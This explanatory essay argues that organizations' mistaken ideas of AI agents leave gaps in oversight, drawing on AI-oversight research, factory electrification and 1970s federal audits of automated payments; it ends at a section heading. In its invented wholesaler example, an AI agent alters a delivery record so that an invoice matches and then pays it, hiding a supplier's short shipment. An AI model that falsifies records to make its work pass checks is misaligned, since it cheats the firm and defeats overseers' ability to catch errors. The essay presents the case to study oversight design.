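# How organizations' mistaken ideas of AI leave gaps in the oversight of AI agents

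## How can a wrong idea of what AI is leave an organization without oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps itself and carries them out using tools such as files, databases, email or code. Organizations now give agents work that employees used to do, including programming, data analysis and processing suppliers' invoices. The organization that uses an AI system is its *deployer*, as distinct from the company that built it. The deployer decides which systems the agent can reach, which of its actions need a person's consent and who reviews the results. It bases those decisions on its idea of what the agent is, which may be wrong.

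One explanation for the failures of AI agents is that wrong ideas of what AI is leave gaps in oversight in predictable places. Other possible explanations are bad engineering, commercial pressure, and unreliable AI models. The history of electric power and computers may offer evidence about the first explanation, because organizations misunderstood both technologies for years before they used them well.

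### What an agent does with a goal

Older business software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. In an agent, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines it, a language model (the kind of AI that also drives chatbots) determines which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the work is under way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the sequence. The user states a goal in plain language, and the model interprets it and turns it into a plan. A second component, the action layer, executes the plan by calling tools and connected services. If a tool returns an error or a file is missing, the model may revise the plan. This continues until the agent delivers an output and leaves a record of its actions.

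Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a commercial agent that watches a mailbox for suppliers' invoices and drafts entries in accounting software. It works through the same screens as a human user, using captions and tooltips to choose each step. When the software rejects an entry, the agent can process the error message, adjust the entry and try again. This is useful but slightly worrying, because an agent with an invoice to finish has a reason to look for an entry that the form will accept, where a clerk might stop and wonder why the first one was rejected.

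*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and notes that vague instructions give an agent more discretion over how to do it. Passi and Singh similarly distinguish delegating action, the performance of a task, from delegating discretion, the judgment about what procedure to follow. A driver who uses a navigation app delegates little more than route-finding. A manager who tells an agent to clear this week's invoices also lets it decide what clearing an invoice involves, such as whether a small mismatch matters, when to ask the supplier, and whether it is acceptable to edit a record. Often nobody has written down the answers, because the clerk who handled the invoices knew them.

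The harm a bad answer can do depends on the agent's *permissions*, meaning what an account or program is technically able to read, change or delete. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes permissions from autonomy, the ability to work without further direction. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy comes from how somebody has configured the system. A model that is harmless in one firm could therefore empty a bank account in another.

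### Mental models and technological frames

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it fails. People can have one without knowing how language models work. A finance manager who thinks an AI agent is like the payroll program has a mental model that will shape what she checks.

*Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993), a working paper that became a journal article in 1994, introduced the term *technological frame* for the assumptions, expectations and knowledge about a technology that members of a group share. Orlikowski and Gash expected people's frames to depend on their jobs. Technologists would see a tool to design and deploy, managers a way of doing business that should bring financial returns, and users something that may or may not help with today's task. When groups' frames differ on something important, Orlikowski and Gash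 call them incongruent and predict difficulty and conflict.

The evidence came mainly from one office of a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees. The firm had bought Notes, a Lotus program for email, shared databases and group discussion, for all its consultants. The fieldwork took place over five months in 1991 and included more than ninety interviews. The chief information officer thought Notes would transform the business. The consultants had heard little about it and compared it to software they already knew. One asked whether it was a new version of the 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and another called it "big email". They then used it largely for email. Technologists and users saw Notes differently, but managers saw it much as the other consultants did, partly because almost none of them had had a say in buying it. The study therefore did not find the expected three-way division among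 technologists, users and managers.

Orlikowski and Gash found that the technologists assumed the firm's existing norms of confidentiality and its habit of multiple reviews would cover the shared databases. "Notes does not raise any new issues," the chief information officer said. Many consultants disagreed. They worried about who could see client data, and about colleagues relying on a memo that a later one had cancelled. Orlikowski and Gash report no leak and no bad memo reaching a client, so they documented a belief about safeguards, not a failure of them. Still, the belief is a clear early case of people assuming that an *existing check* will go on working. An existing check is a safeguard that somebody designed for human workers or older software, and that stays unchanged when a new system takes over the work.

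People now understand AI in terms of older things too, but they disagree about which ones. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found frames ranging from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker. Their data end in 2024, before most firms had encountered AI agents. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies technological frames more narrowly, to generative AI. It distinguishes users who see generative AI as a deterministic tool that gives consistent output under their control from those who see it as a collaborator whose output varies and needs refining.

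*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 people who worked with an AI agent at a large technology company. The company had put the agent into the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. The people interviewed had no shared mental model of it. One said, "My teammates are humans," while another's team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. The agent had its own account, which teams could give the same access as a human colleague's. They had to decide how much access to give before they had agreed on what the agent was.

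### Four conditions of oversight

*Oversight* means supervising a system so that people can notice its failures, stop them and put them right. The usual recipe is a *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person reviews or approves what an automated system does. Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, think this gets the problem wrong by treating supervision as a matter of where to put the person. They ask instead what the person must have, and name four conditions:

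- *Knowledge*: a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and how it goes wrong.
- *Observation*: a view of the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions, in a form that a person can interpret, as well as of its final output.
- *Control*: the means to direct and limit the agent, for example by restricting its tools and data or by requiring confirmation before certain actions.
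- *Timely intervention*: stepping in to pause, redirect, undo or shut down before an error compounds.

Intervention depends on the rest of the list, since a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that builders mostly provided intervention and some control in the agents they observed. Their explanation is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. Oversight can also be excessive, because reviewing every action may take a person as much work as doing the job.

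In this scheme, mental models fall under knowledge, but they also affect other parts of it. Someone who thinks of an agent as a calculator will not ask for a log of its reasoning, and so gives up observation without realizing it. If they think of the agent as a trusted colleague, they may not think to limit its tools.

An *oversight gap* is a point where an organization wrongly believes that something would catch a failure. This false belief distinguishes a gap from an accepted risk. A firm has an oversight gap if it thinks somebody checks invoices under $50 when nobody does, but if it knowingly leaves them unchecked, it is accepting a risk, perhaps a sensible one.

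### From a belief to a failure

The explanation being tested is that a mistaken belief about what an agent is leads the deployer to choose permissions and checks that leave a gap in oversight, so they eventually miss a failure.

In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson's accident model STAMP, as summarized in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, attributes accidents to inadequate control. Control can become inadequate when the controller's model of a process no longer matches the process. When an organization deploys an AI agent, the organization is the controller and the agent is the process.

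An oversight gap involves a false belief by definition, because the organization thinks a check exists or works when it doesn't. Finding a false belief behind every gap therefore wouldn't show that mistaken ideas of AI cause the gaps. That would require showing that the false belief about the check comes from a false belief about what kind of thing the agent is. This explanation could be wrong in several ways. For example, firms that understand agents accurately might leave the same gaps because of a deadline or a budget, or firms with quite different ideas of agents might all leave the same gaps.

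Some wrong ideas of AI lead to too much oversight rather than too little. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents by autonomy, from systems that can act only as a person dictates to fully autonomous ones. They warn that applying one standard to all of them creates either dangerous gaps or unnecessary barriers. A firm that mistakes a fixed workflow for an autonomous agent wastes its reviewers' time, and nobody records that waste in an incident report.

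### An invented example: paying the suppliers

In this invented example, a wholesaler of restaurant equipment receives about 400 supplier invoices a month. One clerk, Dana, has handled them for eleven years. She checks each invoice against the order and the delivery record, calls any supplier whose bank details have changed, and then pays. The finance manager signs off on anything above $20,000. The firm now connects an AI agent to its mailbox, supplier register, order and delivery records, and bank, and gives it the goal of paying every valid invoice by its due date.

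Suppose the firm thinks of the agent as ordinary software, which handles the same case the same way every time. Testing it beforehand then seems sensible. The IT department runs 300 old invoices through the agent, finds no errors, and sets up an account that can edit records and release payments but cannot change bank details, which were not in the specification. After that, somebody compares the totals at the end of each month. Then a supplier ships half of an order for forty small ovens and bills for all forty, a situation that none of the test invoices covered. To make the delivery record match the invoice, the agent changes the record to forty, and then it pays. The totals agree at the end of the month, so nobody notices the error. The missing condition is observation. Nobody thought to check the steps the agent took, because they assumed that a program that had passed its tests didn't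 need to be watched.

If the firm sees the agent as an extension of Dana, she keeps an eye on it, and she would have noticed the ovens. But the firm also sees no need to give the agent its own account, so it runs under her login, which over eleven years has gained the right to change suppliers' bank details. This never worried anyone, because Dana always phones the supplier first. One evening the agent receives an email that appears to come from the oven supplier and gives a new bank account. The agent updates the register and sends $18,000 to a thief, and the log shows Dana's name against both actions. The firm lacked control here because its safeguard was Dana's habit of phoning, and nothing in the login required that call.

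Vendors can encourage this picture. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT assured users that "you're always in control", which Passi and Singh quote to illustrate the faith in a human in the loop. But the gap is not inherent in the technology. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that product has its own user identity, works within permissions that an administrator assigns, and produces only drafts, which a person must approve. When it creates a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until someone unblocks it. Microsoft explains that firms usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by calling the supplier's finance department.

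Finally, the firm might treat the agent as a new employee. It gets its own account, a job title and a junior clerk's access rights, and changes to bank details go to the finance manager, so the thief gets nothing. She reviews all of the agent's work for two weeks, then moves to a sample of ten invoices every Friday, as she would with any promising recruit. That schedule suits a junior clerk, who works at a human pace and will probably ask before doing something odd for the third time. On a Monday night, a supplier sends 70 invoices in a new layout that shows the deposit already paid on a different line. The agent misses the deposit and pays all 70 in full by morning. Friday's sample may well find the error, but too late to prevent the overpayments.

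Giving an agent an employee's job title also leads people to assume it has that employee's skills. Anyone hiring a payables clerk would expect the clerk to compare invoices with orders and notice unusual ones. Microsoft lists purchase-order matching and anomaly detection among the features its agent does not support. A deployer that relied on the job title without reading the list of limitations would have a gap in its invoice checks from the first day.

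Some experimental evidence suggests that describing an AI as an employee can lead some managers to check its work less accurately. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents with errors planted in them. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but they were told that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The label made no significant difference across the 813 managers in the final sample, but it did among those whose firms already list AI agents on their organizational charts. For these managers, the AI-employee label lowered the score for review accuracy by about 7 points from 44 out of 100 under the tool label, a relative fall of roughly 16%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility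 to themselves. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* gives an example of this attitude from the interviews. At a firm with an agent named Kevin, people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

This result is only suggestive. In the initial survey, 23% of managers worked at firms with AI on the org chart, so the subgroup probably has fewer than 200 people, divided among three labels. The firms had also chosen for themselves whether to put AI on the chart. The same managers were 22 percentage points more likely to request an additional review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money, so a second reader might have caught some of what they missed. The human-employee label produced no comparable drop in accuracy, and Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers were treating the AI employee as neither a tool nor a person. If so, managers relax as if the AI were a responsible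 subordinate, yet do not relax in the same way with a human one, which is an odder mistake than confusing an agent with a junior clerk.

The three gaps at the wholesaler are easy to see because the story was written to show them, and in hindsight a mistaken belief can seem to explain almost any failure. A fair test needs expectations drawn from another source before anyone looks at what agents have done. Electricity and computing are the obvious sources. Both spread through most of the economy and improved for decades, and organizations spent years treating each as a version of something they already owned. The test depends on whether those histories show which gaps to expect in the oversight of agents.

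## Why did factories take forty years to use electricity well?

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a motor probably first drove machinery in an American factory the following year. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. Factory owners put motors where steam engines had stood, and many of them had decent reasons for going no further. The familiar explanation leaves out those reasons and is that owners thought of the motor as a better steam engine and took a generation to notice that it could do anything else. If that explanation is right, electrification is a useful precedent for firms that treat an AI agent as ordinary software or as a clerk.

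### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from the reports of engineers and manufacturers who lived through it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these *line shafts* to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to drive the floor above. All the shafts and belts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. By estimates from the time, turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

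The earliest electric factories kept all of this except the engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The electricity came from a dam upriver. This was an improvement because a mill no longer had to stand beside its source of water power, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. A shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

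During the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops, and the managers could stop any section that had no work. This system, called *group drive*, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. It also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

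With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor, so the shafts were no longer needed. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the plant, and lamps could hang where belts had been. The U.S. Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same floor area. A broken motor stopped only one machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, since the walls no longer had to support the shafting, and that materials moved through them faster and more reliably.

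### When the gains arrived

The economist Paul David made this history famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short article on why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He noted that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. According to Devine, the motors' share reached about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) says the share reached half in the 1920s, but David and Wright, like Devine, report that it was just over half by 1919.

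These percentages include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors mounted on individual machines such as lathes, so they overstate how much factories had changed. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. Devine infers that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War, partly because engineers were still arguing about its merits in the 1920s.

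Productivity followed a similar timetable. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital that went into it, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found the acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of *secondary motors*, which drive tools and machines on the factory floor rather than serving as a plant's main source of power. This is the best statistical evidence that the big gains came from changing the factory and not just from buying electricity. But it is only an association, and other things changed in the same decade. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920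 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright treat these changes as a second cause of the surge, largely independent of electricity, so the 1920s boom should not be attributed entirely to factories learning to use motors better.

Ristuccia and Solomou, two Cambridge economists, raise a more basic objection. Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology* because it spread so widely and kept improving. Ristuccia and Solomou use its spread in the early twentieth century to challenge the claim that such a technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity. If they are right, factories that were slow to use electricity well may not have missed a lasting gain.

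Part of the delay would have happened even if nobody had made a mistake. David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread past the halfway mark. In a simple model, a new method lowers the cost of making something by a fraction *g*, and a share *s* of output uses it. The average cost is then 1 − *gs* times what it was, and it falls at the proportional rate *g*(d*s*/d*t*)/(1 − *gs*). If adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve, d*s*/d*t* is greatest when *s* is one half. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks a little later.

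American factories passed the halfway point in adopting electric motors in about 1919, and the surge in productivity followed. Even perfectly informed owners would have produced much the same delay in the statistics if they had adopted motors at the same speed. So the question is why adoption itself took so long.

### What people got wrong about motors

Devine thinks that manufacturers' ideas about electricity contributed to the delay. Until the 1890s, he writes, most of them saw it only as a good way to bring power to a factory and had not yet considered using it to distribute power inside one. The engineer H. C. Spaulding made this complaint in 1891, and blamed this narrow view for the friction and idle shafting that manufacturers continued to put up with.

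In 1893, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, took bids for a power system that had to carry power from a river across a canal. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both proposed to generate direct current at the river and feed it to large motors that would turn the mill's line shafts, so electricity would do the job of a thousand-foot cable. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, instead proposed seventeen 65-horsepower alternating-current motors, each driving a group of machines. They would be mounted on the ceiling, where they would take up no floor space. The mill's owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

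All the bidders had the same river, mill and year to work with, so much of the difference between their proposals probably came from how they thought about the job. Westinghouse can't have lacked the equipment, because it had started selling an alternating-current motor the year before. Oddly, the misunderstanding was on the part of two companies that knew a great deal about electricity. They proposed the old arrangement, while the people who ran the textile mill recognized the better one when somebody showed it to them.

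Buyers and sellers also tended to judge motors by how much coal they saved, which was the wrong measure. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that many factories had bought motors because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. But fuel usually made up between half a percent and 3% of the cost of production, so even a large saving on coal barely reduced total costs. The factories then found benefits that nobody had promised. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Crocker's figures came from manufacturers' estimates, which may have been generous, but they were far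 larger than the share of production costs a factory could save on coal.

The dates suggest that a mistaken idea explains only part of the delay. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. Electric motors of every kind then supplied about 11% of factory drive, and they took about another fifteen years to reach half. The engineers who debated the matter at technical meetings probably knew much more than the ordinary owner, so some ignorance must have lingered. But it seems unlikely that ignorance alone held back a whole industry for two decades after its trade press began explaining the alternative.

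### Why waiting was often sensible

Devine calls the move from steam to electric drive perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of its period, though forty years sounds slow. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. An owner with a sound steam engine had already paid for the engine, the shafts and the building around them. He could add a few motors cheaply, but he would have had to rebuild to get the better layout. Firms building new plants did not have this problem, and many more firms built them in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

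Electricity was also a poor bargain for large factories at first. By 1891 engineers had found that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for turning line shafts when a plant needed little power, but that a plant needing a lot of power did better with its own large steam engine. According to David's figures, the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

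Factories also came to buy more of their electricity. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities. An owner who waited from 1900 until 1915 to electrify could therefore hope to avoid buying a generator.

Most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines, because it required much more motor capacity. Machines that share a motor rarely all need full power at once, so the motor only has to meet their average demand plus a margin, whereas a machine with its own motor needs one big enough for its peak. Ten lathes that each average less than 1 horsepower but sometimes need 5 might share a 10-horsepower motor, but with unit drive they would need ten 5-horsepower motors, or 50 horsepower in total. Devine reports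 that unit drive often required five to seven times as much total capacity. Plants with unit drive saved money on shafts, belts and roofs, which could be lighter, but they usually still cost somewhat more to equip.

Factory machines also had to be adapted to electric motors. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built their products for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for individual motors, and the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools. In 1928 a textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and needed little attention, but they ran well at only one speed, so they were unsuitable for machines that had to work at several.

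Finally, a factory that bought motors still needed someone who knew how to use them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that many of its customers lacked engineers who could do the work. Even experts did not always agree on how motors should be used. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric wrote that it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant. Group drive may have been the right choice for some factories, and it was evidently more than a half-understood version of unit drive.

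Cost and misunderstanding are hard to separate as reasons for the delay, because an owner's estimate of whether a motor would pay depended on which benefits he counted. An owner who counted only the coal it saved would find that it did not pay. If he had also counted the extra output, the same motor might have looked well worth buying. Harry Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) lists "inertia, ignorance, distrust or active hostility" among the obstacles to new machinery, alongside cost and technical limits, and warns that these factors are not independent.

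Neither Devine nor David and Wright estimate how much of the delay came from misunderstanding. The dates suggest that mistaken ideas help to explain where factories put their first motors in the 1880s and early 1890s, but that after about 1900, old equipment that still worked, expensive power and unsuitable machines probably explain most of the delay.

### Fire, insurance and oversight

This history concerns benefits that factories were slow to gain. A precedent for failures of oversight would be a case where people overlooked a danger because they thought of a motor as a steam engine.

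At the Columbia mill, the proposals based on the conventional idea of what a motor was for also carried a fire risk. The two bidders who saw electricity as a replacement for a cable proposed direct-current motors. These gave off sparks at the commutator, the rotating switch that feeds current to the coils, and the air in a textile mill was full of lint. The owners instead chose General Electric's alternating-current motors, which did not spark, and Devine reports no fire.

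In other respects, electrification made factories safer without better supervision. Belts ran between floors through holes that also let fires spread, so some owners had enclosed the belts in costly towers. Without belts, factories didn't need the holes, and manufacturers could put dangerous work in a fireproof room. Devine says many manufacturers paid lower fire insurance premiums after installing group drive. His source is an 1898 publication by Westinghouse, which sold motors, so "many" may be an exaggeration.

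Insurers stood to lose money if a factory's wiring caused a fire, whatever its owner believed about electricity, and they acted fairly early. They backed the testing bureau that William Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, about fifteen years after Edison began selling power, when electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Common safety rules therefore existed long before most factories had changed their layouts. It is unclear from these dates how many fires came first, or whether owners had been relying on precautions that suited steam and gaslight but not electric wiring.

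The electrical case therefore gives good support for expecting organizations to fit a new technology into their existing arrangements, and to keep those arrangements as long as they work and are expensive to replace. They may do so even after they understand the technology. The case is much weaker evidence about oversight. A mill owner with a motor in the basement wasted power on idle shafts, but he could see them turning and did not think any check was preventing the waste. Computers are a closer comparison because they took over bookkeeping and payments, where clerks had been checking one another's work.

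## Which controls failed when organizations misunderstood computers?

Early business computers mostly printed reports. A clerk or manager still checked them for mistakes and decided what to do, much as before computers. By the 1970s, computers at many US government agencies were sending out payments, bills and shipping orders without anyone reviewing them first, and safeguards that had depended on somebody reading the paper stopped working. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), an issue of the electronic data processing (EDP) newsletter *EDP Analyzer*, pointed out that private firms had similar systems but seldom discussed their losses. Much of the evidence therefore comes from government auditors and the courts.

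### Decisions that nobody reviewed

The fullest account is *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO sent questionnaires to 15 agencies, which described 128 programs that started an action without a person necessarily reviewing it first. Together, these programs produced more than 1.7 billion payments, bills, orders, notices and other actions a year that nobody reviewed. These included $26 billion in payments, $10 billion in bills, and orders to buy, ship, repair or dispose of goods worth $8 billion. The true totals were higher, because nobody kept a list of such programs and some agencies described only a few typical ones.

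Most of the programs left some decisions to people. A program might release small purchase orders by itself and print out any above $5,000 for an employee to approve. Agencies most often gave a dollar limit like this as the reason for reviewing an action. But 35 of the 128 programs had no review, and in another 42, people saw at most a tenth of the actions.

A dollar limit can catch one expensive mistake but is poor at catching a small one that a computer repeats thousands of times. The Veterans Administration (VA) had this problem with its payments to more than 185,000 veterans in apprenticeships and other on-the-job training. The payments were meant to fall every six months because trainees' wages were expected to rise. When a clerk filled in a form to change a veteran's award, the computer applied the falling rates only if the clerk had entered code 77. Otherwise it kept paying a single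 high rate. The VA's auditors found the code missing from 22 of the 121 forms they tested and estimated the potential overpayments at $700,000.

The designer had forgotten to make the program reject forms without the code. The VA did review education payments above a set amount, but GAO thought this review was of limited use because some types of transaction would never come up for it; the average training check was only about $160.

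In the early 1970s the Army told its supply centers to fill orders from Europe at east coast depots and orders from the Pacific at west coast depots. A person had to review any order that the computer was set to ship across the country first. Army auditors later examined five centers and found that three had never built this review into their software, which left a gap in oversight. At least two were running programs older than the new policy. The auditors estimated the unnecessary transport at $900,000 a year, plus $1.3 million in extra stock.

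In another Army case, a check existed but some orders bypassed it. One agency managed 86 kinds of item that contained radioactive material. Before shipping one, a manager had to confirm that the customer was authorized to receive it, knew it was radioactive and knew which safeguards to use. The computer held an order for the manager only if the item's record carried code 8. Auditors found the wrong code on 29 of the 86 items, including 18 that the files listed as needing no special handling. In one year the computer filled at least 38 orders for those 18 items, a total of 423 units, without any manager seeing them. Anyone who asked would still have been told, sincerely, that a manager reviewed radioactive shipments. Most of the miscoded items had been in the supply system for between 4 and 13 years. A health physicist's study later found that, luckily, the customers could use them safely.

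The Navy's example suggests that not every long-lasting error should be blamed on a mistaken belief. The Navy used a computer to decide which aircraft parts to overhaul, and spent about $145 million on overhauls in one year, mostly on the program's recommendations. The program counted some requirements twice. It also kept counting orders that customers had canceled, because its designer thought cancellations would be rare. GAO estimated that canceled orders caused about $10 million a year in unnecessary purchases and repairs, at least $3 million of it through automated decisions.

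A false belief about customers created the error, but the Navy kept paying for it for five years after its auditors pointed out the problem with cancellations in 1969. Officials agreed with the auditors, said that other work would delay a fix until 1971, and did not set up a project to make the correction until June 1974. They told GAO that people in the Navy had disagreed about which cancellations to count and that the programmers had more urgent work. The inventory managers had not pressed for a fix either, since lower recorded demand could have meant a smaller budget.

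GAO also counted the faults in 32 audit reports from seven agencies:

| Fault | Times reported |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, wrong or outdated decision rules | 30 |
| Programming errors | 10 |
| Faulty rules or faulty programming (auditors' reports did not make clear which) | 14 |
| No check for missing input | 11 |
| Incomplete, incorrect or outdated data | 49 |

A single audit report could contribute several faults, so these figures are not shares of the 32 reports. EDP Analyzer was therefore wrong to report faulty decision rules in "30 of 32 cases".

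GAO asked people with experience in software design about the causes of these failures. Of those who answered, 233 rated wrong ideas about the transactions a program would have to process as at least a moderate cause, and 22 rated them a small cause or none. For deadlines, the split was 216 to 40. The wrong ideas were mostly about the work, such as how often customers cancel orders or clerks leave a box blank, so a designer who understood computers perfectly could still make these mistakes.

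There is better evidence of a misunderstanding among the people who wrote the agencies' rules. None of the agencies GAO contacted had separate rules for programs that acted on their own decisions. The agencies managed these programs like ones that gave people information to read. Internal auditors examined a given function every two to eight years, usually without regard to whether a computer was making its decisions. GAO concluded that nobody had recognized these programs as a separate problem. If so, the rule writers mistakenly believed that a program that pays people needs the same supervision as one that prints a report, and this mistake removed the check that a reader had provided.

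The Defense Department disagreed. Its comptroller told GAO that special quality controls, on top of the usual audits, gave managers more control over automated systems than over manual ones. He may have been right on average. GAO believed that most of the computers' decisions were correct, and it did not compare their error rate with that of the clerks they had replaced. But a program that gets a rule wrong applies the mistake to every case until somebody finds it, not just to the cases one clerk would have handled.

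The Social Security Administration had a better method. It continuously checked random samples of its computers' decisions, so even small payments had a chance of being checked, and it found errors in both programs and data. Even so, it launched Supplemental Security Income, a large benefit program, without full monitoring in place.

GAO recommended something similar for the whole government. Each agency would identify its automated decision programs and check enough decisions to see whether they were going wrong. Independent reviewers would assess new designs, and agencies would test the decisions before a program started and periodically afterwards. Most agencies agreed about the problem but not all the remedies. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare objected that reporting on hundreds of programs would waste its time. The National Bureau of Standards agreed to write technical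 guidelines but still had to ask for the money. About twenty years after businesses and agencies began using computers for this work, the federal government was still deciding who should write the rules for supervising them.

### Auditing around the computer

Internal auditors might have found these errors sooner, but many *audited around the computer*. They compared some of the input documents with some of the output figures, and did not examine the program or its controls. This method works tolerably well when every step leaves a paper trail, but it can't show how a program would treat a kind of transaction that isn't in the auditor's sample. An auditor can find that out with a *test deck*, a set of invented transactions, originally on punched cards, some of which contain deliberate errors. Auditors had known about test decks since at least 1965.

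In 1974 members of the Institute of Internal Auditors suspected that their colleagues were doing this part of the job badly, and asked for a study. IBM provided $500,000, and the institute hired Stanford Research Institute to do the work. According to EDP Analyzer, the researchers concentrated on organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting computer equipment. They sent the chief executives of 500 such organizations in the United States separate questionnaires for senior management, the head of data processing and the chief auditor, and 283 organizations responded. They also surveyed almost 100 government agencies and almost 600 organizations abroad, and visited 45 organizations in North America, Europe and Japan. The institute published the results in 1977.

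All three groups listed errors and omissions, improper controls and poor system design among their main concerns, so they did not think computers were infallible. But they disagreed about who should make sure that controls existed and worked. Managers took responsibility for controls on manual procedures in their own departments, but when a computer was involved, they tended to leave the controls to the data-processing staff. EDP Analyzer observed that senior executives did the same, while data-processing managers cared more about getting systems to work and running them efficiently than about controls.

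Managers were mistaken about the organization as much as the machine. Once the accounts were on a computer, they treated accuracy as a technical matter and stopped checking it themselves, though they were well placed to do so. A payroll manager who knows nothing about programming can still tell that a part-time employee shouldn't be earning more than the director.

Organizations left out some controls deliberately. The researchers studied four systems closely, including one that approved credit for a large retailer, and noticed apparent gaps in the controls. The companies' managers replied that the missing controls would cost more than they were worth. This was hard to disprove, because hardly anyone had compared the costs and benefits of such controls. The study probably made ordinary practice look better than it was, since it focused on organizations with large computer budgets.

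In the same year, Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, described auditors in 12 federal agencies in *Computer Auditing in the Executive Departments* (Staats, 1977). He found some excellent work but also audit staffs who said they lacked the technical skill to examine computers and tried to avoid them altogether. Only 234 of the Defense Department's 2,264 professional auditors had extensive training and experience with computers. Auditors at the housing department had checked how staff prepared information for the payroll computer and what it produced, but had not thoroughly tested the controls in the programs that calculated pay. At a VA center that processed about $7.4 billion in benefits in a year, the resident auditors had not reviewed the controls over computer processing at all because, they said, they didn't have enough people.

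Many of these auditors seem to have known what they were missing, so a shortage of skills and staff explains their behavior at least as well as a wrong idea of computers does. The executives above them were more likely to have had a false belief, since they received an audit report and could reasonably assume that somebody had audited the computer.

Auditors who did examine the computer systems often found problems. The Agriculture Department's auditors ran a test deck through a new payment system about three months before it was due to start. The system accepted transactions it should have rejected, and the department corrected it before any real money was involved. Auditors at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared more than 400 Medicare case files with the computer's output and found differences in 30% of them. These methods were useful, and auditors had begun to describe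 them more than a decade earlier, yet Staats judged that none of the 12 agencies had enough capability.

### Equity Funding and the computer's share of the blame

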